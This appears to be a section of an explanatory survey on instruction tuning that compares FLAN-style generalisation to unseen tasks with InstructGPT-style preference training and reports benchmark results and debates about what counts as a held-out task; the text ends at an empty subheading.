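# Two goals of instruction tuning: generalising to unseen tasks and matching human preferences

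## What instruction tuning is and where its two aims came from

Instruction tuning trains a language model to respond to requests. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and train it further on instructions paired with responses, such as a question with its answer, an article with its summary, or a request for a poem with a poem. This stage accounts for much of the difference between a raw text predictor and a chat assistant like ChatGPT.

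Instruction tuning took shape in 2021 and early 2022, with two different aims. Researchers at universities and at Google wanted models that could perform kinds of tasks they had not been trained on, given only a description. Researchers at OpenAI wanted models whose answers people would prefer. Both groups used the same basic training step on similar models, and the name "instruction tuning" now covers both, so it is easy to mistake evidence of success at one aim for success at the other.

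### What a pretrained model does with a prompt

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually come next in the training documents more probable. When a person supplies a prompt, the software picks a next token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The output is a continuation, the kind of text that tends to follow such a prompt in the training documents.

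Hanada (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* that a pretrained model may continue a question with a string of related questions instead of answering it. This is a reasonable prediction, since exam papers and pages of frequently asked questions look like that, but it doesn't help the person who asked.

Both lines of work start from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI tested it by changing only the prompt, not the model's parameters. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contained only a description of the task. The one-shot setting added one solved example, and the few-shot setting added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. At the time, developers usually fine-tuned models instead, retraining them for each task on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled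 examples. Brown and colleagues granted that the zero-shot setting can be "unfairly hard" even for people. Someone told only to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" would not know which columns to include.

The examples helped very unevenly on reading comprehension, where the model answers questions about a passage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives these scores for GPT-3. The RACE figures are accuracies, and the others are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

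| Dataset | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 |
| CoQA | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| QuAC | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| RACE (high school) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 |
| RACE (middle school) | 58.4 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), the Google Research paper behind the instruction-tuned model FLAN, started from GPT-3's weakness when given no examples and cited reading comprehension as a case. GPT-3 showed this weakness on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, and on SQuAD 2.0, but hardly at all on the other reading comprehension datasets. The published gap on DROP and SQuAD 2.0 probably understates the effect of having no examples, because Wei and colleagues learned from the GPT-3 team by email that the "zero-shot" prompts for both datasets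 contained solved examples from the same passage as the test question. Their own pretrained model, LaMDA-PT, with 137 billion parameters, scored 11.1 on SQuAD 2.0 with no examples and 34.9 with three.

A few examples in the prompt can help a great deal, partly because they show the model what kind of text should come next. When the OpenAI researchers gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news story, it often produced replies and follow-up tweets, as if the sentence had come from social media. With three earlier articles in the prompt, it reliably wrote articles. A related difficulty arises in LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage marks the missing word as the last one, so the model also assigns probability to longer continuations that make sense. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports 76.2% accuracy with no examples, 72.5%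 with one fill-in-the-blank example, and 86.4% with several, which made the pattern clear.

The clearest case is sentiment classification. On a standard set of film-review sentences, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, Wei and colleagues measured 51.0% for LaMDA-PT without examples and 92.3% with five. Five examples are hardly enough to teach a model to recognise praise, so the ability must have come from pretraining, and the prompt without examples failed to elicit it.

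This explanation doesn't fit every gap. When GPT-3 had to restore a word with stray symbols between its letters, it succeeded in 8% of cases with no examples and 67% with a hundred, which its developers took as a sign that the model learns such artificial tasks from the prompt. Training on instructions can plausibly replace examples that only identify the task, but it is less obvious that it can replace examples that teach the model a new one.

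Wei and colleagues suggested that zero-shot performance was weak because a prompt without examples may look too little like the pretraining data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from GPT-3 and addressed another problem. They argued that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making the model larger does not remove this mismatch. Such a model may invent facts, produce toxic text or ignore the request, and better zero-shot scores on DROP would not have fixed these problems.

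### One loss, two kinds of data

Both groups responded with supervised fine-tuning: further training on pairs of a prompt and the response that ought to follow it. Write *x* for the instruction together with any input, such as the passage to summarise, and *y* for the response, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T. The model, with parameters θ, builds the probability of the whole response one token at a time:

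p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p_θ(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The standard loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum:

L(θ) = − Σ_{t=1}^{T} log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Training averages the loss over many pairs and adjusts the parameters to lower it. Suppose the right response is the single token "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. For a story of 300 tokens, the loss is a sum of 300 such terms, each measuring how well the model predicts the next token of the given story from the prompt and the story so far. This is the pretraining loss computed only on the response, with the instruction serving as context.

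The formula has no term for quality. The loss depends only on the probability of the one response in the dataset, so giving a higher probability to an equally good response does not lower it. This matters little for a yes-or-no question but a good deal for a story. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the loss on held-out demonstrations had stopped improving after one pass over the training data, and the model was overfitting. They still trained for 16 passes, instead of stopping early to best predict the reference text, because the longer training raised the ratings that people gave to the model's answers.

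Both projects trained a model on instructions paired with responses, but the pairs came from different sources. Wei and colleagues converted 62 existing research datasets into instructions, took up to 30,000 examples from each, and used the datasets' own answers as the responses. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers of OpenAI's programming interface and some from hired labellers. The labellers wrote a response to every prompt. After this supervised fine-tuning, the labellers ranked outputs of the model, and the researchers used those rankings in a second round of training.

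The two projects also tested their models differently. FLAN's developers scored its output automatically, with measures such as accuracy, on types of task they had kept out of training. InstructGPT's developers mainly asked labellers which outputs they preferred, using prompts from customers whose requests were not in the training data.

### An entailment item and a story about a bear

What counts as a good answer can differ greatly between the two lines of work, as two prompts show. The first prompt is built from an entailment item, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. In an example invented for illustration, the first sentence is "The museum closed its east wing in March for repairs", the second is "Part of the museum was shut in March", and the dataset labels the second as following from the first. A FLAN-style template, a fixed wording with slots for the two sentences,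 turns this item into a request such as "Given the first sentence, must the second be true?" Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset, so the same kind of item appears in several wordings.

They also listed the permitted answers at the end of each classification prompt, here "yes", "no" and "impossible to say". Earlier work had compared the probabilities of a few fixed answers and taken the highest, which can go wrong when there are many ways to say the same thing. If a model gives 0.25 to "yes", 0.20 to "certainly", 0.15 to "it does" and 0.30 to "no", comparing only "yes" with "no" picks "no", although the affirmative answers together have twice the probability. Listing the options gives the model a basis for putting that affirmative probability on "yes".

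Scoring is simple and needs no human reader. Accuracy is the share of test answers that match their labels, and guessing among three classes would score about a third. When Wei and colleagues tested entailment, they had removed every entailment dataset from the training mixture, so the model had not seen that task during instruction tuning.

For the second line of work, Ouyang and colleagues give a fictional prompt, modelled on real customer requests, that asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. If this prompt were in the demonstration set, a labeller would write such a story, and supervised fine-tuning would raise the probability of that story token by token. The test has no reference story. A labeller reads the model's story, compares it with a baseline model's output, and rates its overall quality from 1 to 7.

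Some of this can be checked like the entailment item, such as whether the bear goes home, and the labellers did record whether an output met the explicit constraints in its instruction. But a story can meet all three conditions and still be dull, and no answer key can settle whether it is. Scoring stories by their overlap with a labeller's own would give a better story a lower score for using other words. Human judges don't provide a single fixed answer either, since the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. They also hadn't sent the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what each customer wanted.

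Using preference judgements to measure task accuracy works no better. If a labeller has to choose between two models that both correctly answer "yes" to the museum question, they will either call it a tie or judge something other than entailment, such as politeness or length.

### Two ancestries

The two ways of judging an answer came from separate research traditions. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the one that led to FLAN. Early researchers in this tradition, including Raffel and colleagues (2020) in their work on Google's T5 model, fine-tuned a model on many tasks at once without instructions, hoping it would then do better when fine-tuned again on a single task. UnifiedQA, by Khashabi and colleagues (2020), framed a range of tasks as question answering, using prompts to specify what was wanted. In April 2021 Mishra and colleagues released Natural Instructions,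 a collection of 61 tasks with written instructions, and used it to train a 140-million-parameter model. FLAN followed in September with a model almost a thousand times larger.

Wei and colleagues explain that most earlier multitask training aimed to improve results on the training tasks themselves or in new subject areas, whereas they wanted better results on tasks the model had never trained on. Natural Instructions already had that aim, though its prompts included solved examples alongside the instruction. Instruction tuning kept the datasets from the older multitask work and the practice of measuring results against reference answers.

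InstructGPT grew out of research on learning from human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used people's comparisons instead of a hand-written reward to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models, for continuing text in a given style and for summarisation, and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) developed the summarisation work further. These projects dealt with one or two fixed tasks, so their models had little need to read instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a direct application of the method to a broad range of language tasks. Once prompts could contain any request, following instructions became part of the problem. Askell and colleagues (2021) proposed language assistants as a testbed for alignment research. Ouyang and colleagues call that work concurrent with their own, and took from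 it the criteria "helpful, honest and harmless".

The two aims also came from different groups. Academic groups and Google Research did most of the work on generalising to unseen tasks, and they wanted general performance on language tasks. InstructGPT came from OpenAI's Alignment team, which was concerned with whether a model acts as its user intends. Paul Christiano and Amanda Askell, each the lead author of another paper in that line of work, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Its review of earlier research puts "cross-task generalization", with FLAN and Natural Instructions as examples, under a separate heading from alignment and human feedback. Longpre and colleagues also separated the two, limiting their study to generalisation from instructions "without human feedback". They did so partly because so little feedback data was public, and partly because they thought such training already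 showed promise for producing answers that people prefer.

By 2024, generalising to unseen tasks had begun to look like the older of the two aims. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), a paper on improving the responses in instruction datasets, describes early instruction tuning as an effort to generalise across tasks by increasing their number and variety. According to the paper, more recent work no longer defines tasks explicitly and builds its data around the questions people ask in practice.

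## Zero-shot generalisation to unseen tasks

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, put the aim of generalising to unseen tasks in a compact notation. Each task *t* has an instruction *I*_t, a set of inputs *X*_t and a set of correct outputs *Y*_t. A model *M* should satisfy

M(I_t, x) = y, for (x, y) in (X_t, Y_t)

In the museum example, the instruction *I*_t is to decide whether the second sentence must be true given the first, *x* is the pair of sentences, and *y* is "yes". The task counts as unseen if training used none of its items, so the model can learn the task only from *I*_t. Wang and colleagues usually included two solved examples in *I*_t, which makes most of their results few-shot.

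The equation would look the same for a task the model had been trained on. Deciding how much to keep out of training is difficult because a task can have a new name and still be nearly the same as one the model was trained on.

### What counts as unseen

Some earlier work called a task unseen if the test dataset was left out of training. Under that rule, a model could train on SNLI, a dataset of entailment questions, and RTE, another entailment dataset, would still count as unseen, even though the model would be doing the same task with different sentences. Wei and colleagues set a stricter rule for FLAN. They grouped datasets into clusters by task type, and to test on any entailment dataset, they removed all seven entailment datasets from training.

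Wang and colleagues held out 12 categories, covering 154 tasks. They also removed every training task that drew on the same dataset as a test task, even if the task itself was different. FLAN had no such rule, so SQuAD stayed in the training data when Wei and colleagues tested entailment. One of their entailment datasets, QNLI, reuses questions and passages from SQuAD.

Longpre and colleagues tested Flan 2022, a much larger successor to FLAN, on two benchmarks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks on which Google's PaLM model had scored below human raters. They call both "held-out" because neither was in the training data. But that data did include other question-answering sets, including the multiple-choice science questions of ARC, so MMLU might well count as seen under FLAN's original rule.

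Entailment is a good case for testing these rules because other tasks closely resemble it. Two sentences are paraphrases if each follows from the other, so a model trained to detect paraphrases has been trained on something very like entailment. Wei and colleagues kept the two in separate clusters, as the research literature does, but removed the paraphrase data when they tested entailment and the entailment data when they tested paraphrase. They did not remove BoolQ, a reading comprehension dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. One of their BoolQ templates begins "Can we conclude that", and a template for ANLI, an entailment dataset, contains almost the same question about a paragraph, so the model they tested on entailment had probably already been trained on that question.

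Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) separated training tasks from test tasks differently in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the paper that introduced the model T0. They also tested entailment but, unlike FLAN's team, left paraphrase datasets in training. They kept both entailment and sentence completion, where the model picks the most likely ending for a passage, out of training because they thought the two might be too similar. FLAN had trained on sentence-completion datasets such as StoryCloze when it was tested on entailment, so neither model's entailment score meets the other team's standard for an unseen task. Both teams concede that the grouping is partly a matter of judgement. Webson and colleagues grouped datasets by format instead of skill, partly because "commonsense" datasets range from grade-school science to US cultural norms.

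None of these rules covers pretraining, so "unseen" means unseen during instruction tuning. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which can train a model to answer questions from memory. They suspect that such material accounts for much of what language models can do without examples. Wei and colleagues looked for test items in their pretraining data and found that almost every passage in DROP and SQuAD 2.0 overlapped with it, though the overlap hardly ever included the question and answer. When they scored the items without overlap, they found no sign that the overlap had inflated the results much.

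### How FLAN was trained and tested

Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters, including entailment, translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and answering questions from memory. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task. For film reviews, the model usually had to judge whether a review was positive, but a reversed template had it write a review instead. During training, they used a randomly chosen template for each item and listed the permitted answers at the end for classification tasks. They also limited the weight of large datasets so that none would dominate.

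Training ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens in total, roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion used in pretraining. To test several clusters, Wei and colleagues repeated this training once for each cluster, leaving that cluster out. "FLAN" is thus a family of models, and its results on entailment and French translation come from different members.

The fairest comparison is with LaMDA-PT, because FLAN started from that model and so had the same pretraining. The table gives some of Wei and colleagues' results, with FLAN's scores averaged over its templates. Translation is scored with BLEU and WebNLG with ROUGE-1, both of which measure overlap with reference text. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

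| Test | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| TriviaQA (questions from memory) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| ANLI, round 1 (entailment) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| WebNLG (turning data into prose) | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 |

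On the first three tests, instruction tuning on other tasks helped the model about as much as solved examples in the prompt. On ANLI, only instruction tuning helped. On WebNLG, examples helped more than instruction tuning, and adding them to FLAN's prompt raised its score to 68.5. Wei and colleagues suggest that examples help most when the output is long or complex, because they show the model what form the output should take.

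The result that drew most attention was that FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although it was the smaller model. It also beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For each dataset, these counts use the template that did best on a separate development set, so they favour FLAN somewhat more than its averages across templates do. FLAN and GPT-3 also had different pretraining data, which is not a problem when comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT.

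### What made the difference in FLAN

FLAN is LaMDA-PT finetuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the tasks, Wei and colleagues trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, for example an English sentence followed by its French translation with no request to translate. They trained another with the name of the task and dataset in place of an instruction. They then tested all versions on four kinds of task left out of training.

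| Training prompt | Test prompt | Entailment | Reading comprehension | Questions from memory | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| None | Instruction | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instruction | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

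Training without instructions gave an average score 18 points lower than training with them. The version trained and tested with dataset names scored highest on entailment, but most of its lead came from CB, a dataset with only 56 test items. The experiment supports the claim that instructions matter in training, but it doesn't show what the model learns from them, since an instruction can convey the form of the answer as well as the meaning of the task.

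In another experiment, Wei and colleagues held out entailment, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, and trained on between one and seven of the other task clusters. The average score on the three held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. They added the clusters with the most datasets first, so the results cannot separate the effect of more task types from that of more datasets, or show which cluster helped most. A follow-up kept all seven clusters and varied the number of datasets in each. Going from one dataset per cluster to four raised the average on the held-out clusters by almost 10%.

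Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already looked like pretraining. On seven tests of commonsense and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three. Scores fell from 57.0 to 56.4 on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, and from 68.3 to 67.3 on Winogrande, which asks what an ambiguous reference in a sentence refers to. Wei and colleagues argue that a model trained to continue text needs no instruction to continue a sentence. FLAN also failed at some very easy requests. It could not return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead.

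### T0 and the wording of prompts

A month after FLAN, Webson and colleagues released T0, an 11-billion-parameter model from BigScience, an open research collaboration. They wanted a much smaller model than FLAN that could generalise in the same way and was less sensitive to how a user phrased a request. They put out an open call for prompts, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions responded. The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The organisers asked for variety, and one prompt for detecting duplicate questions is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

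Webson and colleagues trained T0 on 39 of these datasets and tested it on 11 datasets from four types of task that were absent from training: entailment, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). They reported the median score over all available prompts, without using a development set to choose among them. On 9 of the 11 datasets, T0 matched or beat every version of GPT-3, the largest of which had about 16 times as many parameters.

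The two exceptions were HellaSwag and Winogrande, where FLAN had also fallen short of GPT-3, so Webson and colleagues tested the explanation that instructions are redundant in such tasks. When they removed the instructions from HellaSwag, T0's accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, which suggests the instructions had been hurting performance. Removing them from Winogrande made little difference, so the failure there remains unexplained.

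The two projects got different results on how much varied wording helps. Wei and colleagues expected ten templates to stop the model from fixing on one phrasing, but found almost no difference between one, four and ten. Webson and colleagues compared one prompt per dataset with an average of 5.7, and the median score rose on 8 of 11 datasets. Adding prompts that reverse or otherwise alter the task raised it further on 9 of 11. Webson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because P3's prompts vary more than FLAN's. The number of datasets may also matter, because in FLAN extra templates had a small effect with one dataset per cluster and none with four. A model trained on enough different tasks may have to use the instruction to identify the task, even if the wording varies little.

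Training on more datasets did not consistently make T0 less sensitive to prompt wording. When Webson and colleagues increased the training set from 39 datasets to 49, the median score rose on all five datasets they checked, but the spread between prompts narrowed on only one. GPT-3 appears to have been even more sensitive. When they tested it with ten prompts for RTE, a task with two possible answers, nine produced accuracy close to guessing.

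### From dozens of tasks to thousands

To collect many more tasks, Wang and colleagues invited contributions to Super-NaturalInstructions on GitHub, and 88 people supplied 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Some tasks came from existing datasets and others from intermediate steps in building a dataset, such as rating the quality of a paraphrase. Contributors also invented tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task has examples of correct and incorrect answers and a definition, which averages 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN's instructions. One or two other contributors reviewed every submission, usually over four to six rounds, and paid crowdworkers then commented on the English instructions.

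Wang and colleagues trained T5 models on the collection and named the result Tk-Instruct. They scored outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording follows a reference answer. On 119 unseen English tasks, the 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 62.0, higher than InstructGPT. T5 without instruction tuning scored 30.2, hardly better than the 28.5 from copying the answer of a random example. A T5 model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3, a rough upper limit.

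T0 did well on its own tests but scored only 32.3 here. Wang and colleagues suspect that their long definitions and solved examples differed too much from T0's training prompts. Their own models showed a similar weakness. When the test prompts contained only definitions, a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct trained on definitions alone scored 45.0, while one trained on pairs of examples scored 22.4. Training on both together gave 42.1 with definitions alone and 49.0 with examples alone, each close to the score of the model trained only on that format. A model that generalises to new tasks can therefore still do badly when the prompt describes them in an unfamiliar way.

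Flan 2022 combined the earlier collections (the original FLAN data, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions) with dialogue data, programming data and chain-of-thought examples, whose answers include the reasoning that leads to them. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on about 1,800 tasks from this mixture. The resulting model, Flan-PaLM, scored 9.4% higher than PaLM on average across their benchmarks, so even a very large model gained from instruction tuning.

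Longpre and colleagues tested which parts of the recipe mattered by training a 3-billion-parameter T5 with one part removed at a time. They also trained the same model on the older collections. The "trained tasks" in this table are eight question-answering and entailment datasets from the training data.

| Training data | Trained tasks, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot |
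|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 73.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 |
| without input inversion | 73.8 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 |
| without balancing of sources | 71.2 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 |
| without few-shot prompts | 72.5 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 |
| without chain of thought | 73.3 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| FLAN (2021) only | 68.4 | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 |
| P3 only | 70.5 | 46.1 | 34.1 | 26.0 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions only | 50.3 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 10.4 |

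Input inversion, already used in some FLAN templates, gives the model an answer and asks it to write the question. Removing it lowered zero-shot MMLU scores by 8.6 points but did not lower performance on the trained tasks. Testing only on those tasks would have made inversion look useless. The most obvious explanation is that inverting a dataset in effect creates a new task, adding variety that helps only on unfamiliar tasks.

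Including few-shot prompts in training raised zero-shot MMLU from 47.3 to 50.3, though Longpre and colleagues had thought that training for one kind of prompt might worsen performance on the other. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, the original FLAN data alone gave slightly better zero-shot results than the full Flan 2022 mixture.

### How scores grow with the number of tasks

Both Wang and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues trained models on random subsets of their tasks, and both found that scores on unseen tasks rise log-linearly. If *n* is the number of training tasks, the score is roughly

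score ≈ a + b × log₂ n

Each doubling of *n* then adds the same amount, *b*, so going from 8 tasks to 16 helps as much as going from 800 to 1,600. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, scores on MMLU were still rising at the full 1,836 tasks for every model size except the smallest. Scores on the trained tasks, however, peaked at around 200 tasks in total and then declined, later and less steeply in larger models. The same eight trained tasks were in every subset, so the decline presumably occurred because other tasks took training time or model capacity away from them.

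Wang and colleagues found that performance on unseen tasks levelled off at 64 examples per task. Larger models did better, but training on more tasks could make up for a smaller model. T5-large trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks (48.4).

The formula treats all tasks as equal, but Longpre and colleagues warn that they aren't. They started from a mixture with equal weight on each source, which scored 47.3 on MMLU, and left out one source at a time. The score fell to 46.8 without Super-NaturalInstructions, which supplied roughly 1,550 of the 1,836 tasks. It fell further, to 44.7, without the P3 datasets that FLAN had not already covered, though these supplied far fewer tasks. A small random subset of tasks consists mostly of Super-NaturalInstructions, and a larger one is more likely to include the sources that matter most for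 MMLU. Some of the rise in the log-linear curve could therefore come from including those sources rather than from the number of tasks.

*OPT-IML* (2022) is further evidence that the number of tasks explains only part of zero-shot performance. It tuned models of 30 and 175 billion parameters on about 2,200 tasks, and Longpre and colleagues estimate that 94% of these also appear in Flan 2022. The tuned models improved on their base models on four sets of instruction benchmarks, but the larger one scored 49.1 on zero-shot MMLU, below the 50.3 of a Flan 2022 model with 3 billion parameters. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining. Among the differences in instruction tuning, Longpre and colleagues think the templates and the mixing of zero-shot and few-shot prompts probably mattered most.

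*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) extended the approach to more languages. It introduced xP3, which pairs data in many languages with English prompts, and used it to train models with 300 million to 176 billion parameters. Super-NaturalInstructions includes a test on 35 tasks in languages other than English, where a multilingual Tk-Instruct scored 66.1, though simply copying the answer from a random example scored 50.3.

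### Do small models gain?

Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned models of five sizes and tested them on task clusters left out of training. The models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved, but those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion got worse. Later work seems to contradict the result for the smaller models. Webson and colleagues found clear gains at 3 billion parameters, and most of Longpre and colleagues' experiments used a model of that size.

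Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's whole capacity, whereas a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions. Later results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0 still improved after training on 39 datasets. Longpre and colleagues found that T5-Base, with about 220 million parameters, was still improving on MMLU with more than 1,800 training tasks.

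Webson and colleagues offered two other explanations but did not test either one separately. The first is the difference between the base models. LaMDA-PT reads text from left to right and learned only to predict the next token. T5 has an encoder that reads the whole prompt at once and a decoder that writes the answer, and most of its pretraining consisted of restoring missing pieces of text. Earlier research had found that kind of pretraining much more effective for later fine-tuning. The second explanation is the greater variety of P3's prompts.

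The choice of baseline may also have contributed, though neither paper discusses this. Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT the prompts written for GPT-3, which resemble ordinary text, because it scored near zero on most generation tasks when given instructions. Asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Webson and colleagues gave the untuned T5 the same instruction-style prompts as T0. The gain they measured therefore includes learning to handle instructions at all, an advantage that Wei and colleagues had largely removed from their comparison. A small model could plausibly show a gain in Webson and colleagues' comparison but a loss in Wei and colleagues'.

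More recent evidence makes a general size limit unlikely. *DIVE* (2026), a method for generating practice tasks that require software tools, raised Qwen3-8B's scores by an average of 22 points on nine benchmarks outside the training distribution. Qwen3-8B is a left-to-right model like LaMDA-PT and has 8 billion parameters, the size at which FLAN's results were still negative. This isn't a repeat of FLAN's experiment, because Qwen3-8B had far more pretraining than a 2021 model and DIVE adds reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning. But it suggests that the harm came from something particular to FLAN's models, data or comparison.

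### What kind of variety helps

The number of training tasks doesn't show how similar they are, and later work has tried to separate the effects of number and similarity. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) does this in a setting simple enough for similarity to be measured. Each task is a linear function that the model must infer from examples in its prompt, and each function corresponds to a point on a sphere. The researchers drew training tasks from caps of different sizes on this sphere. With a small cap, a transformer learned a solution that worked only for tasks similar to its training tasks. Once the cap extended to about 120 degrees, the transformer could also handle tasks on the opposite side of the sphere.

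*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches a compatible result. It shows mathematically that training on tasks from several low-dimensional subspaces can let a model solve tasks that had no chance of appearing in training, and it finds the same pattern in small models such as GPT-2. Both studies concern tasks learned from examples instead of instructions, and nobody has a measure of the difference between summarisation and entailment equivalent to the angle on a sphere. Still, the studies give a reason to expect a thousand similar tasks to help less than a hundred very different ones.

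*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tests the effect of prompt wording in real language models, using two puzzles, Sokoban and an arithmetic card game. After supervised fine-tuning with a fixed prompt, models could not follow changed instructions, but varying the prompts during training largely fixed this. Varied wording mattered much more here than in FLAN, perhaps because a model with only one puzzle to learn can ignore an instruction that never changes.

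Other work compares variety with quantity directly. In *DIVE*, increasing the variety of tools and tasks improved results on unfamiliar benchmarks more than adding data did, even with a quarter as much data. *Forge* (2026), which trains models by reinforcement learning on hard optimisation problems, also concludes that diversity drives generalisation more than quantity does, but from weaker evidence. A model trained on ten kinds of problem averaged 53.6 on tests outside its training distribution, and one trained on three kinds averaged 53.0. The ten-task model had less than a third as much data for each kind of problem, so variety at least made up for the reduced data, but a lead of 0.6 points is thin support for the paper's conclusion.

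## Following an instruction versus producing the right kind of answer

A model can score well on an unseen task without using the instruction. In the museum example, it could ignore the question and still answer correctly, because two similar sentences followed by "yes", "no" and "impossible to say" already look like an entailment item. To test whether the wording matters, a researcher has to change it, for instance by asking whether the second sentence is longer than the first, and see whether the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The researcher could also keep the original question but ask for the answer in capital letters. A model might get the entailment right and still write "yes" in lower case.

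These prompts test three abilities: solving a new kind of task, responding to what an instruction means, and obeying explicit constraints on the answer. Researchers in both lines of work call all three "instruction following", but a model can have one without the others.

### Right answers to the wrong question

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested how much a prompt's meaning matters when models judge whether one sentence entails another, using questions mainly from RTE. They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds. Some gave proper instructions, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the second sentence. Some asked for a related task, such as judging whether one sentence paraphrased the other, and some for an unrelated one, such as judging whether the text was sports news. The rest put either an irrelevant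 remark or nothing between the two sentences. The models tested included T0, which Webson also worked on.

"Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?" compares several models fine-tuned on between 4 and 256 examples, using templates with proper, irrelevant or misleading instructions. The models learned as fast with an irrelevant remark about boiling fish flakes as with a proper instruction. GPT-3 showed the same pattern when it was given 16 examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned. Most models learned more slowly with some kinds of misleading instruction, but the kinds varied from model to model.

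Without examples, only the T0 models did much better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did no better with proper instructions than with misleading ones. Only T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version trained on more datasets, scored higher on average with proper instructions than with each of the other four kinds. But it also scored 78% when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that answered that question would have said "yes" each time and scored 52.7%.

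The choice of answer words had a much larger effect than the instruction. In one comparison, ALBERT, a model with 235 million parameters, learned from 32 examples, and its median accuracy differed by 22.2 points depending on whether "yes" or "no" stood for entailment. T0 often learned faster from an irrelevant question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper instruction answered with "cat" or "dog".

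The models made some use of the prompt, since they did far worse when there was no text between the sentences. Webson and Pavlick concede that accuracy cannot measure understanding directly, because a model might in some sense understand an instruction but fail to follow it. But a user who asks about grammar and gets an answer about entailment is badly served whether or not the model understood the question.

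### Training on definitions with the meaning removed

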